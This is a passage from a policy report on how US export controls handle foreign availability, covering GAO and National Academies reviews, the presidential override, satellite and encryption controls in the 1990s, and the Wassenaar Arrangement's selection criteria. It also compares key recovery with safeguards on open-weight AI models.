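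The Commerce and Defense departments did not share their evidence properly. Commerce offered to let Defense read its files at Commerce's offices, but Defense said it lacked the staff to do so and wanted photocopies. Defense also did not supply the documents behind its own comments.

The jig grinder and wire bonder cases show how long the process could take. Defense recommended that the President override Commerce's findings for these items and for 16-bit microcomputers, and the White House considered the requests for about four months. In June 1987 the President's National Security Adviser told Commerce that the President had declined and directed it to begin decontrol. Commerce did not publish the wire bonder finding until September, after Defense had produced new information that it claimed disproved foreign availability. Commerce published the jig grinder finding only in December.

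Exporters could still face a long wait after a positive finding. Commerce published its finding on wafer saws on 8 July 1986 and lifted the licence requirement for non-Communist countries six days later. Exporters could not sell the saws freely to the Soviet bloc until March 1987, after CoCom had agreed.

GAO recommended that Commerce explain more fully what evidence it accepted and that the two departments set up a procedure for sharing information. It did not judge whether Commerce's decisions were correct. Its figures predate the stricter deadlines that Congress was considering, so they describe the procedure at its slowest. In 2014 and 2015, SEMI's claim took about seven months from submission to finding.

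A panel convened by the National Academies, the US scientific advisory bodies, made a more basic criticism after examining the personal computer decision. In *Finding Common Ground* (1991), its subpanel on computer technology called the procedure "seriously flawed". It found that terms such as "sufficient quantity" and "availability-in-fact" had no satisfactory working definitions, so each agency could interpret them to suit its own concerns, and there was no quick way to settle the resulting disputes. The procedure also required evidence that people in the restricted countries were already using a product, so findings of foreign availability tended to come late.

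The subpanel proposed a test for computer hardware that left less room for interpretation. A product would count as a commodity, which officials generally should not control, if it met six of eight conditions. These included worldwide production of at least a million units, a price below $25,000 and producers in at least two countries outside CoCom. The AT-class computer passed easily. The subpanel also suggested that controls expire automatically after a period linked to price, perhaps two years for a product costing up to $4,000 and ten years for one costing a million dollars or more. Agencies could appeal an expiry they considered dangerous.

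Such a test would be quicker and harder to manipulate, but it would no longer be tied to the control's purpose. A cheap and plentiful product can still matter to an army, as Cheney argued about computers, and a foreign product can be inadequate for military use even if it sells in the millions.

Congress later considered giving foreign availability more weight. A witness at a U.S. Senate hearing described a bill that would have let companies export any item with foreign availability or mass-market status to essentially anyone in the world without a licence. The Congressional Research Service's *The Export Administration Act* reports that industry groups supported such provisions, arguing that governments could hardly control technology in a global market, while opponents thought they would gut the export control laws. Congress did not replace the 1979 Act until 2018, when it adopted the looser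 clause described above.

The procedure appears to get little use today. BIS expects only two submissions a year, and its *Foreign Availability Assessments Q&A Guidance* still uses the etching case of 2014 and 2015 as its example for exporters.

### Foreign supply argued outside the procedure

Companies also raise foreign supply when BIS asks for comments on new rules. They do not have to prove the four criteria, and BIS decides how much weight to give the point. After the chip equipment controls of October 2022, one commenter objected to a control on equipment for depositing thin layers of cobalt. The commenter said the control also covered tools that manufacturers had used for more than a decade to make older chips, and that these tools were available outside the United States. BIS dropped the control, explaining that its wording was not focused on advanced chips. BIS therefore did not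 have to rule on foreign supply.

Another commenter argued that certain basic chipmaking items were already so widely available in China that restrictions on producing them there would fail even if US allies joined in. BIS replied only that it gave priority to coordinating controls with other governments. That does not answer the objection, since allied cooperation cannot remove a supply that already exists inside China. BIS gave a better reason elsewhere in the rule, where it said it wanted to keep China from developing its own equipment industry because such an industry would weaken the controls on advanced chips. BIS also invited comments on changes in foreign availability since October 2022.

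The sale of Nvidia's AI chips to China has raised the same argument. Nvidia designed its H20 chip for the Chinese market, with performance low enough to stay within US limits. In April 2025 the US government told the company it would need a licence anyway, and in July it said it would grant licences. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, argued that China's Huawei would supply the market if Nvidia could not. Opponents replied that Huawei's chips were worse for many purposes and that Huawei could not make enough of them. Jeffrey Kessler, the Under Secretary in charge of BIS, had told Congress in June that Huawei could make at most 200,000 AI chips that year.

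These disputes concern comparable quality and sufficient quantity, but the government did not settle them through a foreign availability assessment. In August 2025 President Trump announced that the government would take 15% of Nvidia's revenue from H20 sales in China. In December he said Nvidia could also sell its much more powerful H200 to approved Chinese customers, with the government taking 25%. In January 2026 BIS issued a rule to consider licence applications for such chips case by case, subject to conditions including a limit on the volume sold to China.

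Chinese regulators questioned Nvidia about alleged security risks in the H20 and discouraged Chinese companies from buying it. A government may discourage purchases of a better foreign chip to protect a domestic manufacturer, so this does not necessarily mean that China has enough good chips of its own.

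## When a control stays although foreign supply exists

A finding of foreign availability does not always end a US export control. The President can override the finding on national security grounds. Officials can also keep a control for foreign policy reasons, which Part 768 does not cover. Congress can also write a control into law that officials have no power to lift.

### The national security override

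Under Part 768, the President may keep a control despite foreign availability if he decides that lifting it would harm US national security. If the assessment began with a company's claim or on the Commerce Secretary's own initiative, the head of any agency can recommend an override. The Defense Department can therefore go to the President after losing an argument with Commerce. If a technical advisory committee certified the foreign availability, the regulation lets only the Secretary of Commerce recommend an override.

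An override lasts six months, during which the US government must negotiate with the governments of the supplying countries to end the supply. The President can extend it by up to 12 months if, before the first six months end, he certifies to Congress that the talks are progressing and he decides again that lifting the control would harm national security. As GAO noted, if the talks have not succeeded after 18 months, Commerce can no longer require a licence.

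The government must also explain publicly why it is keeping a control. When the President overrides a finding that a company or the Secretary initiated, the administration notifies a committee in each house of Congress that negotiations are starting and explains why the control matters. The Bureau of Industry and Security then publishes the finding of foreign availability, the President's decision, a concise statement of his reasons and an estimate of the economic impact. The President therefore has to accept the evidence that foreigners sell the product and say why he is keeping the control anyway. Exporters cannot appeal his decision.

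Once negotiations end, BIS keeps the control only to the extent that the negotiations have eliminated the foreign supply. If foreign companies are still selling the item, BIS stops requiring a licence for the destinations that the assessment covered. If a government agrees to cut off the supply, BIS in return lets American companies sell the item to its country without a licence.

Lifting an ineffective control could harm national security, most plausibly because the control might become effective if the other suppliers joined it. The United States could hardly ask another government to restrict a machine that American companies were selling freely, so lifting the control early would weaken its position in the talks. The time limit fits this explanation, since there is no reason to keep waiting once negotiations fail.

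### Prepreg equipment and wire bonders

In 1989, President George H. W. Bush used an override to keep export controls on equipment that makes prepreg, resin-impregnated fibres that manufacturers mould and cure into light, strong parts for aircraft and missiles. Commerce had opened an assessment on 18 April and found on 18 August that controlled countries could get comparable equipment from foreign sources in sufficient quantity.

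Four weeks later, Bush (1989), in *Memorandum on Presidential Determination on Prepreg Production Equipment*, ordered the control to stay. He told the Secretary of State to negotiate with the source countries and the Secretary of Commerce to explain the decision to Congress by the time the talks began. He also delegated the decision on a 12-month extension to the Secretary of Commerce. The memorandum does not name the source countries, and it only repeats the statute's wording on why losing the control would be harmful.

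The number of suppliers may partly explain why the same administration had released personal computers from control two months earlier. Negotiating an end to sales by 70 computer vendors would have been close to impossible, but presumably far fewer companies made prepreg equipment.

The National Academies panel dated the override to 15 March 1990, exactly six months after Bush's memorandum, so that may be the date it was extended. The panel did not record how the talks ended. If they failed, the 18-month limit would have required decontrol by about March 1991.

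Positive findings did not usually lead to overrides. The panel counted 14 assessments completed under a 1988 trade law, ten of which found foreign availability. Of those ten, five led to decontrol, one to approved licences and one to the prepreg override, while three were still awaiting action.

A control could stay in place even after the President refused to override a finding of foreign availability. President Reagan declined to override the finding for wire bonders in 1987, but US officials still tried in 1988 to persuade the source country to control them. Its government refused, arguing that the machines were not strategically critical and that the Soviet Union and East Germany already had them. Disputes between US agencies were still blocking action in 1990, five years after the assessment began, so officials who had failed to win an override delayed decontrol for longer than an override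 could have lasted.

Exporters had little recourse when this happened. In 1988 Congress had forbidden national security controls that the United States maintained alone, unless officials had determined that there was no foreign availability. But Congress had also exempted most Commerce Department export decisions from judicial review. The panel suggested allowing judges to correct clear legal errors, such as a failure to end a unilateral control when Congress required it.

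Since the 2018 repeal, the override has rested only on Part 768, like the duty to decontrol that it suspends.

### Foreign policy controls and complicity

If an item is subject to both national security and foreign policy controls, a finding of foreign availability removes only the national security control. Officials can still refuse a licence on foreign policy grounds, as they could for personal computers bound for Libya or Cuba after the 1989 order.

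Equipment for police and prisons is a good example. Under the rules in force in 1990, as the National Academies panel described them, exporters needed a licence to send crime control equipment, such as handcuffs and fingerprint analysers, anywhere except NATO countries, Japan, Australia and New Zealand. The control was meant to keep American police equipment away from governments that did not respect recognised human rights standards, and to distance the United States from abuses.

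Foreign supply does not defeat either purpose. Suppose a government that tortures prisoners can buy shock batons from several countries. A US refusal to sell them may not protect any prisoners, but it keeps American batons out of the police stations, and no American official will have approved their sale. If the control's stated purpose were to prevent torture, the same foreign supply would be a strong argument that it had failed.

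Other foreign policy controls are more vulnerable to foreign supply. The panel listed controls on viruses and bacteria, which the United States maintained to prevent the development of biological weapons. A foreign laboratory willing to send the same organisms would undermine that purpose. Trade embargoes are a mixed case because they are meant both to show disapproval and to push a government to change its behaviour. Foreign supply weakens the pressure but does not stop the United States from showing disapproval.

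The moral argument for refusing to supply an abusive government is that supplying it would make the seller complicit in the abuse. A person can have good reason not to sell a weapon to someone who plans a murder, even if the shop next door will sell one, because refusing avoids contributing to the murder whether or not it happens. A government that licenses exports is in a similar position, because it explicitly permits the sales it licenses. The argument is strongest when the product contributes directly to the abuse, as a shock baton might, and much weaker for a telephone or a lorry.

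Section 6 of the 1979 Act, as codified in the U.S. Code, let the President impose or extend a foreign policy control only if he determined that it was likely to achieve its purpose, taking into account what other countries could supply. He also had to determine that negotiations or other means could not achieve the same purpose. The alternatives Congress named included private talks with foreign leaders, public statements and the withdrawal of ambassadors.

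These controls also lapsed unless the government renewed them every year, with a report to Congress on each legal criterion, according to the Commerce Department's *Foreign Policy Export Controls* from the mid-1990s. From 1985 the President also had to consult Congress and American business before imposing new ones, and he generally could not block exports under existing contracts. But the annual review was a weak check on controls like those on police equipment, because a control meant to keep the United States uninvolved achieves that purpose almost by definition.

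Officials who doubt that a security control would survive a foreign availability assessment may be tempted to keep it by calling it a foreign policy control. In 1990 GAO found that foreign policy controls with security purposes had blurred the distinction between the two categories. The National Academies panel recommended treating controls against the spread of weapons of mass destruction as part of national security policy.

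Critics regard many foreign policy controls as costly symbolism because the buyer gets the product from someone else, the abuse continues, and American workers lose the order. *Export Controls Industrial Policy in Reverse*, a paper from the Economic Policy Institute think tank, argued more broadly that refusing an export licence often "merely denies the business to U.S. producers". According to the National Academies' *Report of the Subpanel on Commercial Aircraft and Jet Engines* (1991), foreign policy controls had affected exports of aircraft and engines far more than national security controls had.

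The main panel's example was the 1982 restriction on oil and gas equipment for the Soviet Union. The United States applied it to companies abroad, although several Western European countries had already signed contracts to help build a Soviet gas pipeline. The panel concluded that the episode had damaged long-standing commercial relationships and contributed to the view that the United States was an unreliable supplier. It advised against continuing foreign policy controls without enough multilateral cooperation to make them effective.

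Supporters of a control meant to avoid complicity can reply that critics are judging it by a result it was never meant to produce. That reply holds for the control on shock batons but not for the one on pipeline equipment. The United States restricted pipeline equipment to put pressure on the Soviet government, so it mattered a great deal whether Europeans would supply it anyway. The United States also tried to restrict foreign companies' sales, which a country does not need to do to avoid being a supplier itself.

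Costs still matter under this argument. A government might reasonably give up a small trade in prison equipment to avoid involvement in torture, but be unwilling to lose much of an aircraft industry over a far less direct contribution to abuse.

A country that refuses to sell may also persuade others to do the same. The European Community and the Nordic countries also restricted exports to apartheid South Africa, alongside a United Nations arms embargo. A government asking others to join such a restriction has a stronger case if its own companies have stopped selling. This reason for keeping a control depends on its results, so it needs evidence that others will follow.

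### Commercial satellites, 1999 to 2014

Congress can also exempt a control from the foreign availability procedure, as it did with commercial satellites. In the mid-1990s the US government was moving satellite licensing from the State Department to the Commerce Department. Chinese Long March rockets carrying satellites made by the American companies Hughes and Loral failed in 1995 and 1996. US investigators later accused both companies of giving China technical help without the necessary licences while analysing the failures. Members of Congress feared that advice on making rockets more reliable would also improve Chinese missiles.

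Congress passed a defence law in 1998 that moved commercial satellites and their components to the US Munitions List, effective March 1999. The State Department administers that list under the *U.S. Code's Control of arms exports and imports*, which authorises the President to control trade in defence goods. Satellite makers could no longer use the foreign availability procedure because it covers only items under Commerce Department control. The President could not reverse the transfer on his own because Congress had written it into law.

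The move also changed the rules for American parts in foreign products. Under the Commerce rules that the National Academies panel described in 1991, a foreign product could generally contain up to 25% controlled American parts by value, or 10% for some destinations, before the United States claimed control over its re-export. The State Department had no such allowance, so a European company that put a single American munitions-list component into a satellite could need US permission before sending the satellite to a Chinese launch site. The panel had already heard many accounts of foreign manufacturers avoiding American suppliers to escape re-export rules.

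European satellite makers responded in the same way. Alcatel Space, later part of Thales Alenia Space, sold satellites it described as "ITAR-free", meaning that they were supposed to contain no American parts subject to the State Department's arms regulations (ITAR). China launched two such satellites, Apstar 6 in 2005 and Chinasat 6B in 2007. European competition existed before the American restrictions, but the restrictions gave European companies a reason to develop a product free of US control and gave customers a reason to buy it.

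American manufacturers blamed the 1999 change for a steep loss of business. Commonly quoted estimates put the American share of the commercial satellite market at roughly 60% to 80% in the late 1990s and half or less by the mid-2000s. The estimates vary partly because some are based on orders and others on revenue, and because they start from different years. Customers order few large satellites each year, so a handful of contracts can change the shares considerably.

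The cause of the decline was also disputed. Demand fell after the telecommunications boom ended around 2000, and European manufacturers were becoming stronger competitors anyway. The fall in market share after 1999 therefore does not show how much business the controls drove away. The sale of satellites advertised as free of American restrictions is better evidence that they drove away some, though not of how much.

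Supporters of the restrictions could also answer that Congress wanted to prevent American companies from helping China build better rockets and missiles, not to protect market share. Satellite sales in Europe are weak evidence of whether it succeeded. Long March rockets became much more reliable after 1996, but it is hard to establish how much the earlier American advice contributed.

By August 2001 satellites were already one of the main subjects of congressional argument over export controls, according to the Congressional Research Service (2001). But Congress did not restore the President's authority to move them from State Department to Commerce control until January 2013. In 2014 the administration returned most commercial communications satellites and many components to Commerce, while the State Department kept military satellites and some of the most sensitive commercial technology.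 Congress left in place the ban on exporting satellites to China or launching them there, so the reform mainly helped American companies sell to other countries.

### What each route asks of its users

The override is the most demanding of these routes. To use it, a President must admit that foreign companies sell the product, publish the cost of keeping the control, and persuade other governments to act before the deadline. He cannot keep the control indefinitely just because he thinks it sets a good example.

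Officials can justify a control on the ground that selling the product would make the United States complicit in abuse, even if the control does not end foreign supply. They need to state that this is their reason, and explain why the sale would make the country complicit and why avoiding that outweighs the control's drawbacks. If they instead promise that the control will prevent abuse, they have to address the evidence about other suppliers.

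Congress, by contrast, can impose a control without making a finding about foreign supply or estimating the cost. The satellite industry could bring evidence to members of Congress, but no procedure required them to consider it by a particular date.

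## Encryption and mandatory key recovery, 1993 to 2000

The controls described so far determined who could buy a product. In the 1990s, US officials also tried to use export controls to change how companies designed their products. They wanted encryption products to include a way for police and intelligence agencies to read messages, and they offered to ease export rules for companies that added it. Products without this feature were already on sale abroad, which makes the policy the closest historical parallel to a safeguard requirement for open-weight models.

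### Keys, escrow and recovery

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. A key is a number, and each bit added to its length doubles how many keys are possible. An eavesdropper who knows the method but not the key can try them all, so longer keys are safer if the rest of the product is sound.

From 1992 US companies could export mass-market software fairly freely if its keys had no more than 40 bits, which allows about a trillion keys. According to the National Research Council's *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996), a student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology found a 40-bit key in eight days in January 1996, using a single $83,000 graphics computer that could have tried every 40-bit key in about 15 days. The Data Encryption Standard (DES), adopted by the US government in the 1970s, used 56-bit keys. There are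 65,536 times as many of those, so the same computer would have needed about 2,700 years to try them all. In July 1998 a civil liberties group built a specialised machine for less than $250,000 that found a 56-bit key in under three days.

Under key escrow, someone other than the user holds a copy of the key, or the parts needed to rebuild it, and gives it to the authorities when they show legal authorisation. Key recovery is a broader term for any arrangement that lets a trusted party retrieve a key. A company might run such a system itself so that it can still read its files after an employee loses a password.

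### The Clipper chip

The Clinton administration announced the first scheme on 16 April 1993. Government engineers had designed a microchip, called the Clipper chip, for devices that attached to an ordinary telephone. According to the White House's *Public Encryption Management* (1993), each chip had a serial number and a unique key, and two custodians each held part of the unique key. During a call, the chip sent the scrambled conversation along with the key for that conversation, encrypted with the chip's unique key, and the serial number, encrypted with a key common to the whole family of chips.

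Police needed a warrant before they could listen to a call. They would record the call, use the family key to read the chip's serial number, and take that number and the warrant to the custodians. The custodians' two parts combined to form the chip's unique key. With it, police could decrypt the key for that conversation and then the conversation itself.

The scheme was voluntary and officials relied on incentives, although in 1993 they declined to rule out legal restrictions if it failed. The Attorney General planned to buy several thousand devices, and the White House (1994) promised that the State Department would let companies export escrowed devices to most users after an initial review. The two key custodians it named, a division of the Treasury and the National Institute of Standards and Technology, were both US government agencies, so a foreign buyer who feared American eavesdropping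 had little reason to choose an escrowed device.

The encryption was strong. Outside experts who examined the secret method estimated that it would be 36 years before breaking it cost as little as breaking DES did then. But in 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T Bell Laboratories, found that a user could replace the data that the police needed with false data, and the receiving chip would still accept the call. This let the user keep the strong encryption without giving the police access. Few private customers bought the devices.

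### The 1996 offer

The administration then turned to software and export licences. In August 1995 it proposed easier exports for programs with keys of up to 64 bits if an approved party held copies of the keys. It made a broader offer on 1 October 1996, when Vice President Al Gore announced that companies could export 56-bit products if they committed to building and selling products with key recovery (Bureau of Industry and Security, *Statement of the Vice President*, 1996).

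To export 56-bit products without key recovery, a company had to submit a plan with explicit milestones. After a one-time review of its product, it would get a six-month licence, renewable if it met the milestones. The arrangement began in January 1997 and would last up to two years, after which these products would again be barred from export. Products with key recovery could use keys of any length. *Modifications to Encryption Proposal*, a memo from Director of Central Intelligence Deutch (1996), shows that Gore had asked for tighter terms about two weeks before the announcement, to limit the damage to law enforcement.

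Americans remained free to use any encryption within the United States. In 1997 a House committee approved a bill that would have required products sold domestically to include access for law enforcement, but Congress never enacted it. Key recovery, or a promise of it, was therefore mandatory only for companies exporting stronger products.

The export rules still affected the domestic market, because maintaining two versions of a product costs money. The National Research Council gave Netscape's web browser as an example. The company sold a boxed version in the United States with keys of up to 128 bits, but it limited the version on its website to 40 bits because foreigners could download it. Americans mostly used the weaker version because it was easier to get.

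### Executive Order 13026

As part of the offer, Clinton moved commercial encryption from the State Department's Munitions List to the Commerce Department's control list. The White House (1996) cited the spread of encryption for protecting private data and the importance of the market to the US economy. The move created a legal difficulty for the administration because the Commerce Department, unlike the State Department, was required to consider foreign supply. Hundreds of foreign encryption products were on sale, so exporters would have had an obvious claim.

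Clinton blocked that claim on 15 November 1996 with Executive Order 13026, *Administration of Export Controls on Encryption Products* (1996). He determined that encryption exports could harm national security and foreign policy "even where comparable products are or appear to be available" from foreign sources, and that officials could not discuss foreign availability in public or in court without revealing classified information. He therefore made the foreign availability provisions of the 1979 Act, and the regulations based on them, inapplicable to the transferred products. The Commerce Secretary could still consider foreign availability when deciding whether to license or decontrol a product, but did not have to act on it.

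The first finding is more reasonable than it may look, because American intelligence agencies searched large volumes of unencrypted foreign traffic. Default encryption in popular American software would have made that search much harder, even though anyone determined to hide a message could already buy a foreign product. The harm depended on how many people used encryption, as well as on whether a particular buyer could get it.

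The second finding is weaker. Foreign companies advertised their products openly, so officials could have discussed what was on sale. American agencies presumably kept secret which of those products they could break, and that information would bear on whether the products were of comparable quality. But the government has handled classified evidence in other foreign availability assessments without abandoning the procedure.

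The order also required much less of Clinton than the national security override would have, because he did not have to assess the foreign products, open negotiations or set an end date.

In December 1996 the Bureau of Export Administration (renamed the Bureau of Industry and Security in 2002) put the transfer into effect with *Encryption Items Transferred From the U.S. Munitions List* (1996). Part 768 of the bureau's regulations still exempts the transferred items from "any mandatory foreign availability review procedures". The foreign availability clause that Congress passed in 2018 makes no exception for encryption, so the legal basis for the exemption is less clear than it was in 1996.

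### What was on sale abroad

Critics and supporters of the controls agreed that foreign encryption products existed, but disagreed about how much they mattered. A National Research Council committee of 16 members, 13 of whom had security clearances, examined the question. Its main source on foreign products was an ongoing survey by Trusted Information Systems, a security company, which had listed 1,181 products worldwide, including American ones, by March 1996.

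The committee was cautious about the list. The company had brochures for all the products but had obtained fewer than 10% of the products themselves. The committee read the literature for some of the foreign products and found dangerous designs. A British product accepted keys of a single character. An Israeli one let users set the minimum key length at zero and came with a "super-password" supplied by the vendor. The brochures presented the products in their best light, so the committee thought testing would reveal more flaws. It did not think American security products were better on average.

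The committee found that export controls had a "nontrivial" effect in slowing the use of encryption worldwide, mainly because few foreign companies offered ordinary software, such as browsers and word processors, with encryption built in. Most foreign products were separate security programs, which people found less convenient and used less. The controls could not affect major powers, which already used their own practically unbreakable encryption. The committee also could not separate the effect of the controls from lack of interest, since few people used encryption in the United States either.

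Senior officials had told the committee that the controls were mainly meant to slow the spread of encryption. They expected intelligence collection to decline eventually and wanted to delay that decline. Controls with that purpose can succeed for years while foreign products are on sale. The committee recommended relaxing the controls without abolishing them, and in particular letting companies export 56-bit DES easily. It feared that tighter rules would help create foreign competitors that did not yet exist.

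Hoffman, Balenson and colleagues (1999) updated the earlier survey from George Washington University in *Growing Development of Foreign Encryption Products*. They posted requests on specialist mailing lists, searched trade directories and the web, and found 805 products made in 35 countries outside the United States, 149 more than in December 1997. At least 167 used algorithms stronger than DES. They bought or downloaded some foreign and American products and judged the two groups comparable in quality on average, but did not report systematic tests.

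Americans for Computer Privacy, an industry-backed group campaigning against the controls, partly funded the survey, which is a reason for care with its conclusions. The list of products and makers was public, though, so anyone could check it. A larger limitation is that a product count does not measure sales, so a program with ten customers counts the same as one with ten million.

The survey's company profiles give better evidence of demand. Baltimore Technologies, based in Ireland and Britain, sold software that routed traffic from 40-bit American browsers through its own 128-bit program, so customers could keep those browsers and fix the weakness that US law had left in them. Brokat, a German company, offered banks stronger encryption than they could get from Netscape or Microsoft. A 1998 report by a US government advisory committee, which Hoffman and colleagues reproduced, credited Brokat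 with half of the European internet banking market. Encryption brought in 10% or less of Brokat's revenue, so the controls had cost American companies business in other software too.

In 1996 most buyers had not switched to foreign products. The National Research Council found that foreign customers still preferred American software for its other features, although they knew its encryption was weak. Banks, which cared most about security, were among the first to look elsewhere. A 1996 joint study by the Commerce Department and the National Security Agency found that some customers chose foreign products because of labels such as "DES" but could not tell whether the products were as secure as advertised.

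The advisory committee also thought that the demand for key recovery had damaged the reputation of American products. Foreign governments and companies were telling customers, falsely, that all American encryption had a back door for the US government. Customers could avoid any suspicion of a back door by buying products from other countries.

Schneier, Seidel and Vijayakumar repeated the exercise in *A Worldwide Survey of Encryption Products* (2016), when officials in the United States and Britain were again proposing mandatory access. They asked readers of Schneier's security blog for help and searched app stores and code repositories. They found 865 products from 55 countries, of which 546 were foreign, 304 were American and the rest were of unknown origin. About 44% of the foreign products were free. The foreign total was lower than in 1999, but both surveys were incomplete, and few of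 the 1999 products were still on the 2016 list.

Schneier and colleagues concluded that switching products was easy, so a mandate would catch only careless or lazy criminals and would expose everyone else to abuse of the back door. Their evidence supports the claim about criminals less firmly than the claim about abuse. They judged the products' quality from marketing material and counted the available alternatives without studying whether anyone switched to them. They also acknowledged that American products were the most widely used. Criminals are not obviously much more diligent than other people about changing their software, and the value of a mandate depends on how many would switch.

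### How published code became exempt

Ordinary software falls outside the EAR once its author publishes it. Clinton's order made an exception for encryption software, which officials were to control for what it could do rather than as information. Encryption source code was therefore controlled even when posted on a public website.

In 1994 the State Department ruled that Philip Karn, a network engineer, could freely export a cryptography textbook containing complete programs, but needed a licence for a diskette with the same programs. The Commerce rules kept this distinction between printed and electronic code. In 1997 supporters of the free encryption program PGP exported its code as printed books, and volunteers in Europe scanned the pages to rebuild the program.

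Karn sued, and so did Daniel Bernstein, a mathematician who wanted to publish an encryption program he had written as a graduate student, and Peter Junger, a law professor who wanted to post programs for his course. They argued that source code is speech and that a licence requirement was an unconstitutional restraint on it. The Congressional Research Service's *Encryption Export Controls* covers these First Amendment challenges. Karn and Junger lost in the trial courts, but Bernstein won. A federal appeals court panel upheld his victory in May 1999, but the court withdrew that decision so that a larger panel could rehear the case.

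In January 2000, before that rehearing, the Bureau of Export Administration's *Revisions to Encryption Items* (2000) allowed anyone to export publicly available encryption source code without prior review, as long as they sent the government a copy or the web address. Posting the code where people in embargoed countries might download it did not count as knowingly exporting it to them. Later amendments moved most published encryption code outside the EAR, and since 2021 BIS has required notice only for code that uses non-standard cryptography. The general exclusion for published material, which matters for AI weights, thus came to apply to encryption late and only after a dispute.

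The appeals court had not settled the constitutional question, but the government risked a binding defeat if it kept the old rule. The exemption also reflected what officials could enforce, since anyone could retype a page of code and copies already on foreign servers would stay there.

### Why the government gave way

The administration relaxed the rest of the controls in stages, and key recovery dropped out along the way.

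| Announced | What companies could export more easily | Main condition |
|---|---|---|
| October 1996 | 56-bit products, for up to two years | A plan to build key recovery |
| September 1998 | 56-bit products permanently; stronger ones for finance, health care and online commerce | One-time review |
| September 1999 | Products of any key length, to non-government users outside seven countries | Technical review |
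| July 2000 | The same, to governments as well, in the European Union and eight other countries | Review without the previous 30-day wait |

The White House's *Administration Announces New Approach to Encryption* (1999) describes the 1998 step, and the Electronic Frontier Foundation (1999) published the terms of the 1999 one. The seven excluded countries were Cuba, Iran, Iraq, Libya, North Korea, Sudan and Syria. The U.S. Department of Commerce (2000) also let foreign employees of American computer companies work on encryption without a licence, and brought the rules into line with the Wassenaar Arrangement's December 1998 agreement. The last step came in the Bureau of Export Administration's *Revisions to Encryption Items* of October 2000. The Bureau's *2001 Foreign Policy Report* (2001) lists the remaining controls as a review before sale, reports after export, and licences for strong encryption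 going to many foreign governments.

The administration had no legal duty to relax the controls because of foreign availability, since Clinton had suspended the provisions that would have created one. It released products according to who would use them, starting with banks and hospitals and ending with governments. This was not the order one would expect from foreign supply, because foreign governments were the buyers best able to get strong encryption elsewhere.

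Commercial pressure probably mattered most. Online commerce was growing quickly, and American software companies, which made about half their sales abroad, did not want to offer weaker security than Brokat. They lobbied Congress together with privacy groups. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Encryption Technology*, five House committees had worked on H.R. 850, a bill to loosen the controls, before the administration changed its policy in September 1999. A Senate committee had approved another bill. Hoffman testified at a U.S. Senate hearing in the same Congress. Congress took no action on the bills after the policy change, which suggests the administration had given their supporters enough of what they wanted.

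The day after the announcement, a Wired reporter asked in *Decoding the Crypto Policy Change* (McCullagh, 1999) why Attorney General Janet Reno had accepted a policy she had opposed as recently as July. Reno took part in the White House's *Press Briefing by Deputy National Security Advisor Jim Steinberg* (1999) alongside the Deputy Secretary of Defense, so the agencies that had most wanted controls publicly supported the new policy. Their support does not show which argument had persuaded them.

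Foreign products strengthened the commercial argument, because without them American companies could have complained about lost features but not about lost customers. The administration had also failed to get other governments to adopt key recovery. GILC's *Cryptography and Liberty 1999* (1999), a survey by a coalition of civil liberties groups, records that the main international guidelines favoured liberalisation and that few countries restricted encryption at home, so foreign supply was unlikely to disappear. Civil liberties groups had opposed key escrow since 1993 without stopping it, which suggests that their objections alone would not have been enough. Their lawsuits, however, probably explain the exemption for published code.

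### Key recovery and AI safeguards compared

Most users did not want key recovery. The National Research Council concluded that it had some use for stored files, where people might lose a key, but almost none for communications, since someone who loses the key to a phone call can call again. Outside access also created a weakness that a thief or a corrupt official could exploit. Honest customers therefore had a reason to buy foreign products, and losing those customers hurt American companies and moved Congress.

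Most users of an AI model would lose little from a safeguard against help with biological weapons. A company that uses a model to sort invoices, for example, has no reason to switch to one that can explain how to make a pathogen more dangerous. The commercial cost of the safeguard should therefore be smaller than the cost that defeated key recovery, provided that the safeguard is narrow. Virologists and security testers would notice a broad one, as would anyone whose model became worse at ordinary science or refused too much.

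A determined criminal who knew about key recovery in the 1990s could buy a German or Swiss encryption program, just as someone determined to get help with a weapon can download a foreign model without the safeguard. Switching may even be easier with AI models, because a person can change models alone, whereas encryption works only if the other party uses a compatible product. Foreign encryption was also usually a separate and less convenient program, while a foreign open-weight model can directly replace an American one.

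But the government expected key recovery to work on people who did not make the effort to avoid it. The National Research Council argued similarly that if phone companies encrypted mobile calls only as far as their own equipment, police could still tap them there, and fewer customers would want devices that defeated a wiretap. A criminal would then have "to go to considerable trouble" to get one. This depended on most people being satisfied with the default, and they were not satisfied with key recovery. An AI safeguard that ordinary users do not mind has a better chance of remaining the default.

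## Foreign availability in the Wassenaar Arrangement

One weakness of key recovery was that other governments did not adopt it. The Wassenaar Arrangement is a standing forum where governments agree on common export controls. Its members also consider foreign availability, but at a different stage from US officials and under much looser rules.

### How members agree on a list

The Wassenaar Arrangement began work in September 1996 with 33 founding countries. It now has 42, including the United States, Japan, India, Russia, Ukraine and every EU state except Cyprus. Unlike CoCom, its Cold War predecessor, it says it is "not directed against any state or group of states". Its members keep two common lists, one of munitions and one of dual-use items, which are goods, software and technology with both civilian and military uses.

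The plenary, a meeting of all members, makes the decisions. It normally meets once a year in Vienna, usually in December, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Wassenaar Arrangement*. Smaller groups prepare recommendations for it. Members decide by consensus, so a single government can block a change that the other 41 want.

The lists have no legal force of their own. Each member writes them into its own law on its own timetable and decides which licences to grant. The Federal Register's *Export Administration Regulations Implementation of Wassenaar Arrangement 2019 Plenary Decisions* (2021), for example, put into US law in March 2021 what members had agreed in December 2019. Members also tell one another about certain dual-use sales they refused, but one member's refusal does not oblige the others to refuse.

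### The selection criteria

To qualify for the dual-use list, an item must be a major or key element in developing, producing, using or enhancing military capabilities. The Wassenaar Arrangement's *Compendium of Best Practice Documents* (2018) tells members to evaluate it against four further criteria:

- foreign availability outside the participating states
- the ability to control exports of the item effectively
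- the ability to specify the item clearly and objectively
- whether another regime already controls it

Supply from other members does not count under the first criterion, presumably because they would control the item too. The second criterion concerns enforcement, which is much easier for a large machine made in only three factories than for a file that anyone can copy.

The third criterion explains why the lists define items by technical measurements. The Wassenaar Arrangement's *List of Dual-Use Goods and Technologies and Munitions List* (2022) controls detonating cord if its explosive core exceeds 64 grams per metre, and a certain heat-resistant plastic film if it is thicker than 0.254 millimetres. An exporter and a customs officer in different countries can measure the same cord and agree on whether it is controlled.

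Software is harder to specify. The lists define "intrusion software" by what it does, such as evading security tools to extract data or alter how a program runs, and exempt debuggers and some other legitimate tools. Members introduced controls related to this software in 2013 and narrowed them in 2017 after security researchers complained that the controls also covered their ordinary work.

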